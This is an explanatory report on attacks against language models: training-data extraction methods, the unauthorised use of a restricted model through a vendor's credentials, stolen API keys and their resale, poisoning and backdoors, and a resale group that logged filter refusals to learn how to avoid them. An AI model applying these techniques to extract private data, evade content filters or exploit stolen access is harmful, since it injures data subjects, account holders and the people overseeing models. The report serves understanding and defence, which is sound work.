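# Attacks that evade access limits on language models or manipulate their output

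## The early expectation and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue or answer the text a person gives it. Some attackers want to recover passages that the model memorised in training and that someone wants kept private. Some want to use a model without its owner's permission. Others want the model to keep serving its ordinary users but give them text that suits the attacker. Early research concentrated on recovering training text. People mostly predicted unauthorised use and slanted answers for the future, and they were fairly cautious about how soon these would happen.

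### How a request reaches a model

A model consists of its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and the code that runs them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it by further training and ignore the developer's conditions on its use. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and sell access to the model's answers. A customer's software sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back through an *API* (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another). Each request includes an *API key*, a secret string that identifies the customer's software to the provider. People who use a chat website or app are identified by the account they log in to. A *proxy reseller* is a service that passes other people's requests to a provider through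 accounts it controls, so the provider sees the reseller rather than the people making the requests.

A model usually receives more than the user's words. The operator, the business that runs the product, adds a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that come before any user's message. The product may also search the web or a company's files and paste in whatever looks relevant. The model has to distinguish the instructions in this combined text from material that is only there to be read. *Prompt injection* is any text in the input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user or operator.

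An *access limit* is any rule or technical measure that restricts who may use a model, from where, how much, or for what. A *safeguard* is an access limit on content that stops a model from answering dangerous requests, through refusals that the developer trains into the model and filters around it. In a *staged release*, the developer gives selected users a model, or a less restricted version of it, before or instead of releasing it to the public. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary engineering technique, but it also lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights.

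A *compromised model* is one whose weights, training data, standing instructions or inputs someone has altered without permission. *Manipulated output* is text that serves an attacker's aim while appearing to be the system's ordinary answer. An attacker can produce it by *data poisoning*, which means placing material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning can install a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a certain *trigger* (a word, name or phrase) appears in its input. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, a backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing.

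Computer security classifies attacks by the property they break. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) defines *confidentiality* as the protection of information from unauthorised access, *integrity* as its protection from unauthorised alteration, and *availability* as the ability of intended users to reach a system in good time. *Training data extraction*, which means querying a model so that it reproduces text it memorised in training, breaks confidentiality. The model works as before, but the attacker obtains text they were not authorised to read. Manipulating a model's output breaks integrity because it changes the answer, even if no information leaks. The person harmed is often a user who believes the changed answer.

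Use without permission fits this scheme less well. Someone who runs up a bill on a stolen API key doesn't extract training data or alter anyone's answers. Distillation without permission comes close to theft of the model, which Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, count as a breach of confidentiality. But other unauthorised use appears neither in their list of threats nor among the ten problems of Jia and colleagues. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman, who wrote the section on misuse in the same volume, separate misuse from security. They define misuse as using a model as its makers intended, for example to generate text, in order to do harm, while security concerns attackers who exploit abilities or flaws that nobody intended. An intruder who gains access to a restricted model and uses it for exactly what its developer built it to do doesn't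 fit neatly into either category.

### Extraction as the starting point

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gave a concrete demonstration of extraction on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The common belief was that such a model would leak very little, because memorisation seemed to go with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training text than on fresh text. GPT-2's error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on fresh text.

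Carlini and colleagues needed a definition that excluded harmless memory, such as knowing how to spell a word. They called a string $s$ *extractable* if some opening text $c$ exists after which $s$ is the model's most likely continuation:

$$s \leftarrow \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns and $N$ is the length of the string. A string is *k-eidetic memorised* if it is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training documents. Memorising a phone number with $k=1$ is a concern, whereas memorising a licence text that appears on thousands of pages, and so has a large $k$, is not.

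The attacker in the study could send text and see the probabilities of possible next words, but could not look at the weights. The researchers generated 200,000 samples with each of three sampling methods and then had to guess which samples were memorised. An obvious clue is *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each token, given the ones before it. Low perplexity means that the model gave the tokens high probabilities. Low perplexity alone is a poor sign that a model has seen a text before, because models also give low perplexity to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to one sentence repeated many times. Comparing two measures worked better. If a passage has low perplexity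 under GPT-2 but high perplexity under a much smaller model, or if an ordinary file-compression program compresses it poorly, then GPT-2 has probably seen that passage before.

Three sampling methods and six such measures gave 18 combinations. The researchers took 100 candidates from each, searched the web for all 1,800, and had OpenAI check them against the real training data. Of these, 604 (33.5%) were genuine training text. The best combination, which prompted the model with a few words from web pages and ranked the results with the compression program, reached 67%. Plain sampling ranked by perplexity alone reached 9%. Most of the 604 were mundane text such as news, error logs and licences, but 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private persons. One random identifier had appeared in only one training document.

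Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more text. Carlini and colleagues found one document that repeated various web addresses a known number of times. The largest version reproduced every address that occurred there at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none. All the text was already public, so the study harmed almost nobody, but it gave only indirect evidence of the risk to private data. Its count of memorised text is also a very loose lower bound, since the researchers inspected only 1,800 of their 600,000 samples. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) used a program to match a billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo, an open model with six billion parameters, against known text. It found 591,475 distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens, and over 30 million when the researchers generated 500 times as much output.

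A further reason why early counts ran low is that they gave the attacker one model and one way of asking. Carlini and colleagues had noticed how much the asking matters. Given only the opening digits of π, GPT-2 continued correctly to 25 digits, and with the words "pi is" in front it got to 799. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, turned this into a different picture of the attacker. Companies offer the same model in several sizes and update it every few months, and a real attacker can query all the versions. So More and colleagues count a passage as exposed if *any* model in a set $\mathbb{G}$, under *any* variation of the prompt in a set $\mathbb{F}$, completes it:

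$$g(F(p)) = x \quad \text{for at least one } g \in \mathbb{G} \text{ and one } F \in \mathbb{F}$$

Here $p$ is the beginning of a training passage, $x$ is its continuation, $F$ is a way of changing the prompt, and $g$ is a model. A single success is enough, but the output has to match the continuation word for word.

This adds to what an attacker can extract because the biggest, newest model does not reproduce every passage that the others do. More and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models published with their training data and *checkpoints*, which are copies saved at intervals during training. They drew 100,000 passages and prompted models of five sizes, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, to complete them. Larger models, later checkpoints and longer prompts did better on average, but some passages came out only from a smaller model, an earlier checkpoint or a shorter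 prompt. Pooling the checkpoints raised the extraction rate to more than one and a half times that of the best single checkpoint. Combining any two kinds of access, such as prompt length and model size, gave two to three times the rate of the basic attack, and a third kind added more, though with diminishing returns.

In their test on personal data, they gave the model the text that preceded each of 2,000 names, numbers and similar details from the training set.

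| What the attacker can query | Share of personal details recovered |
|---|---|
| The best single model | 22.16% |
| Several model sizes | 30.97% |
| Several checkpoints | 33.07% |

Removing duplicate passages from the training data is the usual remedy. It lowered the rates, but the combined attack on a model trained without duplicates still did as well as the best single attack on a model trained with them. Query limits also offered little protection. According to More and colleagues, OpenAI's cheapest paid tier in September 2024 allowed 500 queries a minute to GPT-4 and 3,500 to GPT-3.5, enough for millions of attempts a day.

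There are two reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The researchers held the training data and could tell at once when an attempt had worked, whereas a real attacker pays for every query and must work out which results are true. Pythia is also a research model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the version published in 2025, More and colleagues add a case study on closed-source models and again report that the stronger attacker does better. How much a model leaks depends on how much access the attacker has collected, a result that carries over to other attacks, so even a pure attack on confidentiality depends partly on access limits.

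### What people expected between 2020 and 2023

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. Its researchers assessed possible abuse as security analysts would, by identifying threats and weighing their likelihood and impact. They ranked the likely actors by skill and money, from people who might be able to build a malicious product up to "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term plans, such as state-sponsored ones. To learn about the less skilled actors, they monitored forums where people discuss malware, fraud and misinformation. After the release of GPT-2 in 2019, they found plenty of discussion of misuse, which rose and fell with press coverage, but only a few experiments and no successful deployments. They also asked professional threat analysts about the most capable groups, and the analysts saw no discernible change in those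 groups' operations.

The reason they gave was reliability. A propaganda bot that writes sense 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. They expected researchers to eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors, but gave no date. The forecast was therefore conditional, and the observations behind it suggested very little misuse at the time. It also covered only people who would use a model to write spam or phishing mail, not attackers who tamper with a model that other people rely on.

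*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and several universities held on 14 October 2020. Participants observed that OpenAI could constrain the model's use more easily by keeping it behind a controlled API than by publishing it. This seems right, because a provider who holds the weights can monitor requests and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall weights once they are out. The participants left open who should get access and why, and how to give enough outsiders access to look for problems. The paper reports no test of the API's advantage, for instance against a customer who lies about who they are.

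Some participants also thought the control would not last. They estimated that the leading developers had perhaps six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. On that view, access limits could only provide time to agree on norms. Some thought human writers might remain cheaper than a model for producing propaganda, while others thought automation would easily be cheaper. The group agreed that someone should measure the costs.

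The expectation that attackers would target a model's answers had more experimental support. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li compared foundation models, which are large general models that many applications adapt to their own purposes, to a computer's operating system. They called such a model a single point of failure because one flaw in it could reach every application built on it. They added that a well-defended foundation model could serve as a "choke point" and pass its protection on to those applications. They considered poisoning the most natural danger, since developers train on text scraped from the web with little supervision. In their example, an attacker plants hateful text about a chosen person or company on a few pages linked from Reddit, since GPT-2's training data came from such pages.

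As far as their account goes, nobody had done that to a deployed model, so they cited laboratory results. A handful of malicious files was enough to make a code-completion system built on GPT-2 suggest insecure code. A targeted attack on models that match images with captions required changing as few as two of three million training examples. A single fixed string, added to any input, could make GPT-2 produce predetermined text. These experiments showed that the mechanism works, but left open whether anyone would attempt such an attack and whether it would succeed at the scale and under the checks of a commercial system.

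Jia and colleagues surveyed the same topic and listed ten problems: six of confidentiality, three of integrity and one of availability. The three integrity problems were *poisoning* (the attacker corrupts the training phase), *evasion* (the attacker alters the input at the time of use) and *backdoors* (the attacker does both). They called all three "largely unexplored", but they were referring to self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, and much of their chapter concerns image models. They cite work that had already planted backdoors in GPT-2 and in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Still, research on such attacks against large pre-trained models had not got far, and Jia and colleagues judged that existing backdoor defences, developed for simpler classifiers, did not work well on these models.

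In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues included access limits in a plan for defending against influence operations, which they defined as covert or deceptive attempts to sway a target audience. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* draws on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. It identifies four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that believes it. Defenders can intervene at each point. For access, the report lists stricter usage restrictions by model providers and new norms among developers about how to release models.

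Goldstein and colleagues saw several ways around access limits. As more organisations build large models, propagandists become more likely to obtain one "legitimately or via theft". Propagandists might instead fine-tune a smaller, weaker model (train it further) for persuasion, which would probably cost less than building a large one, though Goldstein and colleagues could not say how much less. They might also pay for a model of their own and use it without being bound by any provider's rules, a concern Bosselut, Grossman and Newman had raised in 2021. Goldstein and colleagues found no single remedy. A social media company, for example, will struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless the model's developer helps.

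They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they listed the particular evasions only as possibilities, with no recorded cases. The four-part scheme describes an attacker who gets text out of a model and then has to distribute it to an audience. An attacker who manipulates an assistant that people already consult can skip that step, because the assistant already has an audience and whatever trust it has earned.

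This report compares these expectations with eight cases drawn from later events and experiments. Four involve access and together cover every part of the definition of an access limit. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 bears on who may use a model. Stolen credentials and their resale bear on who pays, and therefore on how much anyone can use. Distillation campaigns bear on where requests come from and how many there are, and tests of safeguards bear on what a model may do for someone who already has access. The other four cases involve output and differ in the route the attacker uses. In the first, the attacker uses the training process to teach a model to slant its text about chosen names. The second uses poisoned documents in the training data, and the third uses web text and links that an assistant reads as input. In the fourth, someone changed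 the standing instructions of xAI's assistant, Grok, without authorisation in May 2025.

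## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The case is a fairly direct test of the idea, from the 2020 workshop on GPT-3, that a developer can control a model's use by keeping it behind an API.

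### Why Anthropic limited access

Anthropic's main reason for limiting access was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker crash a machine, take control of it or steal data. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the post that announced the release, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Such findings can be used to repair software or to break into it.

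Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes results from outside testers. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no other leading model had done. The testers estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated networks had no active defences. The model failed on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs). These results give more reason to worry about weakly defended networks than about well-defended ones.

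Project Glasswing was the staged release that followed. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model, which Anthropic thought would happen soon. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, did not require the staged release.

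Because Anthropic had restricted who could use the model, it relaxed the limits on what those users could do with it. It used classifiers (programs that sort requests by type) to monitor three kinds of activity. These ranged from work that almost never has a good purpose, such as developing computer worms, to everyday security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers did not block anything, because trusted defenders needed those abilities. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the worst category outright and much of the next. The list of partners therefore served partly as a safeguard, and an outsider who got past it might have faced fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer of a public model. Anthropic does not describe how it set up the classifiers for the vendor involved in the incident.

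### What happened

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The unauthorised users belonged to a private Discord channel. Its members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search unsecured websites, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's post of the same title.

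The group needed both the source's permissions and a guess about where Mythos Preview was located online. The source had permission to use some of Anthropic's models and related software because they had evaluated Anthropic's models while doing contract work for a company. The group based its guess on the format Anthropic had used for its other models. Details of that format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several AI developers with training.

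Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the incident further back, to a compromise of the open-source tool LiteLLM that gave attackers a way into Mercor. It concludes that the Mercor breach caused the one at Anthropic. That seems too strong, because according to Bloomberg the leaked details helped with the guess, but the group also relied on the contractor's access.

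According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models without doing damage. To avoid detection, it sent no requests about cybersecurity and tried tasks such as building simple websites. The source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models, and had so far detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

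Other outlets repeated the story within days, but they were mostly retelling Bloomberg's report, so their number adds little confirmation. The support for each part of the account varies:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders used the model | The source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg |
| They got in on 7 April | The source |
| They combined a contractor's access with a guess | The source; Anthropic's mention of a vendor environment fits |
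| They used the model only for harmless tasks | The source |
| They could reach other unreleased models | The source |
| The access went no further than the vendor | Anthropic, early in its investigation |

The screenshots and demonstration come from The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they don't show what it had done in the previous two weeks. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, the source appears to be the contractor whose access the group used. That person would know how the group got in, but would also have a reason to describe the group's behaviour as innocent.

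In late April, VKTR, a trade publication, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Neither Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on 2 June, nor its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), posted a week later, mentions the incident. There seems to be no further public information on these questions.

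### What failed and what held

A system that controls access has to check who is making a request and whether that person may use what they requested. If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor could pass the first check honestly, as someone with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The system failed at the second check, where permission to use some models was enough to get access to one that Anthropic had promised to a short list of organisations. An address that follows a known pattern is easy to guess, so the system should have refused anyone who guessed it but didn't have permission to use that model.

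The Next Web blames the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials. This gap explains how Anthropic could say that its own systems were intact while outsiders used its most restricted model, since limiting access also depended on the vendor's environment.

Nobody reported a theft of the model's weights, which would have permanently put the model beyond Anthropic's control. The group used access that its owner could withdraw, as with a stolen API key. Its requests went to a model that others controlled, so Anthropic or the vendor might be able to monitor them.

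However, the monitoring that Anthropic describes would probably not have caught this group. The classifiers screened for cyber misuse, and a request for a simple website fits none of their categories. To detect the intrusion, Anthropic would have had to check whether the account was authorised to use the model. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the access from journalists.

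The group's use was harmless, if the source described it truthfully, but that reflects what a few hobbyists wanted to do. It is very little evidence of what a criminal group would have done with the same access, since nothing in the reported route depended on good intentions. The incident also doesn't show that criminals could have worked unnoticed for two weeks, because the classifiers were monitoring for requests for help with an attack. The damage such a group could do would depend on how quickly Anthropic reacted to an alert, and the incident offers no evidence about that.

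*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that if a random online forum got in, China already had too. Lindner gave no evidence that China had access. A state's hackers could plausibly do what hobbyists did, but this group had help from someone with legitimate access.

### How later releases worked

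The 2 June post announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The post did not list them, and Anthropic had already called its partners "carefully vetted" in April, so it is hard to tell how much stricter the vetting became. Vetting partners would not necessarily have prevented the April incident, because access reportedly came through a contractor who evaluated models.

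On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted and went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

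Under this arrangement, most people no longer need to find a hidden model because they already have it behind a filter, so the access limit depends heavily on that filter. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from having a model too disruptive for existing safeguards to releasing a public version in less than three months.

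Anthropic also began to require that it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Its stated purpose was to catch new attacks, especially ones spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It did not mention the April incident, but an investigator would need stored traffic to check a claim that intruders had only built websites. In September it introduced another option for businesses. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This is better for customers' privacy, though it presumably leaves less to examine if the monitoring misses something.

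On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.

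*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, still had access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. After government approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, and also restored Fable 5. It was still negotiating access for the remaining partners, so some of the defenders it had chosen lost part of their head start.

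### Time for defenders against more ways in

The case for staged release is that it lets defenders use the model while attackers have to wait. An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone reported that it had found and patched 271 in its Firefox browser. But the partners were finding flaws faster than they could verify, disclose and patch them. Knowing about a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone installs a patch, so the number of discoveries overstates the benefit of the head start.

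The head start is also short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June 2026. In 2020, participants in the GPT-3 workshop similarly estimated the leading developers' head start at 6 to 9 months. Some critics doubted that the danger justified the secrecy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the release to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, and the outside test results partly counter his criticism, but they don't show how much harm a wider release would have done.

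Lindner's objection was that the partners themselves make a leak likely. Some 40 companies can easily mean thousands of employees with access, and each addition makes it likelier that the model reaches someone who shouldn't have it. A simple calculation shows how fast this grows. Suppose that each of $n$ organisations independently has a probability $p$ of letting an outsider in during some period. The probability of at least one leak is then

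$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For illustration, if $p$ were 1%, the probability would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Real organisations differ in security, and their failures are not independent because they share suppliers. The count should also include vendors that appear on no list of partners, like the one in April.

Lindner's argument about leaks of access is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that staged release is useless. A leak of access ends when someone notices and closes the account, and any repairs the defenders have made by then remain in place. The disagreement is largely about how fast the developer can detect an intruder compared with how fast the intruder can do harm. A developer also can't keep the list of users short forever. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber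 tools. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocked requests. It also announced that day that the Glasswing partners would move into one of those levels.

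## Stolen credentials and the resale of model access

The group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly used a contractor's permissions. Other outsiders steal a company's API key or cloud account, or buy one from a thief. The model stays with its provider, and the victim pays for every request. Goldstein and colleagues thought in 2023 that propagandists might steal a model itself, rather than access to it.

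### What a stolen key is worth

A provider treats any request with a valid key as the customer's own, answers it and adds the cost to the customer's bill. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a thief can resell a stolen key, use it for computation at someone else's expense, and conceal their identity, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

The thief also gets whatever permissions the owner had. A cloud account can give much broader permissions than a single key, since its holder may be able to create new keys and turn on new services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which attackers turned on language models at companies that had never activated them. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case in which attackers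 used an administrator's leaked key for Amazon's cloud to subscribe the victim to AI models.

The security trade calls this *LLMjacking*. The cloud security company Sysdig claims to have coined the word in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* It is modeled on "cryptojacking", which means using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers' motives ranging from free personal use to selling access to people whom a provider has banned or who live in sanctioned countries. A stolen key lets those buyers get around limits on who may use a model and from where.

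Sysdig defines the word to include the use of exposed servers as well as stolen keys. In June 2026 its researchers described attackers using a model on a server that the owner had left open to the internet without a login. The attackers were testing an automated hacking tool, though Sysdig did not see them use it against anyone else.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The most detailed public account of a resale business comes from a lawsuit. On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reported. The claims included computer fraud and racketeering. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It calls the wider group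 Storm-2139. This account is Microsoft's, and no court seems to have tested it at trial.

The group targeted the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content, and then found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. An Azure key is a random string of 52 characters, too long to guess realistically. Microsoft told the court that it did not know precisely how the group had obtained all the keys. Its public announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, states that members scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but this may explain only some of the stolen keys.

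The group sold access to the service along with software that let buyers use it without writing code. A buyer typed a description of a picture into a program on their own computer. The request went through a relay server to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, and the relay returned the image that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had made. Microsoft divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users. The providers also gave instructions for producing forbidden content.

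Microsoft accepts only customers who meet its criteria for the Azure OpenAI Service, and the stolen keys let the group bypass that screening. Microsoft also filters customers' requests and the results. The group's software recorded which requests the filters had refused, and Microsoft alleges that this helped the group work out how to avoid refusals. Some approved customers can loosen the filters or turn off Microsoft's monitoring for abuse, and a thief with one of their keys would presumably benefit from those changes too.

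Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including misogynistic pictures and sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Its filings omit the images and the celebrities' names. Three of the seven users it still listed without names did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft discovered the thefts because of the prohibited content, so it might have taken longer to notice a group whose customers made only permitted images.

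The complaint says little about how much money was involved. It puts Microsoft's loss at more than $5,000 in a year, which is simply the threshold in the computer fraud law. One email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a relay with over 3,500 users and thefts that might total millions of dollars. This email is weak evidence, because Microsoft says several of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

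In the lawsuit, the court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, and the first filing helped Microsoft gather the information it used to identify the four defendants. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft took the reaction as a sign of deterrence. It does show that members were worried, but they could still move to another website.

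Microsoft also said it was preparing criminal referrals. Its later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, claims that the seizures cut off the group's revenue. The summary mentions arrests or prison sentences in some of Microsoft's other cases but none in this one. No final judgment seems to have been reported.

### Bills and resale in 2026

In 2024 Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day, and two years later investigators were reporting actual bills of that size. Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Mandiant had responded that year to cases in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Charges exceeded $100,000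 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access, according to the report as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

The price of a current model shows how much use such a bill represents. The Next Web gave the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 as $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. If $q$ is the share of tokens that are output, then a charge of $100,000 pays for

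$$N = \frac{100{,}000}{4(1-q) + 20q} \ \text{million tokens}$$

This gives 5 billion tokens if they are all output and 25 billion if they are all input. With three input tokens for each output token, the average price is $8 per million and the total is 12.5 billion. Spread over a day, that is about 145,000 tokens, or roughly one novel, every second. A thief can only use that much by running many automated programs at once or by serving many customers.

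The Google report describes suppliers, which break into companies, and sellers, which run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", proxy services that pool stolen keys and resell access to them. Some resellers' customers want large volumes of answers for distillation. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concluded that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. At $8 per million tokens, $60 pays for 7.5 million tokens, so an unlimited plan would lose money on heavy users if the seller had to pay for their tokens.

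A reseller can also offer a low price by substituting a different model. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Anthropic's model Claude but secretly sent the requests to another model. The group's software also stole the buyers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

One supplier to the $60 service used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. Help Net Security attributes a bill of nearly $1 million to those calls, or almost $2 per call. At $8 per million tokens, $2 buys 250,000 tokens, which is a lot for an average call. Infor.pl gives the same call count and bill but doesn't say that the whole bill came from those eight hours, and the charges may well have built up over a longer period.

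### Attacks that ran on stolen keys

Some thieves use stolen access for their own attacks. Anthropic investigated several groups of criminals whom it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. During several break-ins, they stole AI keys from the software vendors of the companies they were attacking. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website.

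Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' environments and that the attackers did not compromise its own systems. It had said much the same about its systems after the Mythos incident.

Anthropic does not explain why the key lasted three weeks. The attackers may have used it too little to run up an alarming bill, or nobody may have been checking. A single French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests would blend in with those of the legitimate owners. Such attacks mostly harm people other than the key's owner, who might see only a modest rise in the bill.

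Another group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It used prompt injection on an AI vendor's automated testing system to obtain the vendor's keys for several providers. The group tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed, but the stolen keys let the group continue its attacks at the vendor's expense.

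### Where the controls act

Companies can limit this kind of theft at several points:

| Control | When it acts | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor sign-in | When a person logs in | Use of a stolen password |
| Short-lived keys | After a set time | How long a stolen key works |
| Usage alerts | After unusual requests begin | How long misuse goes unnoticed |
| Spending caps | When charges reach a set amount | The size of the bill |

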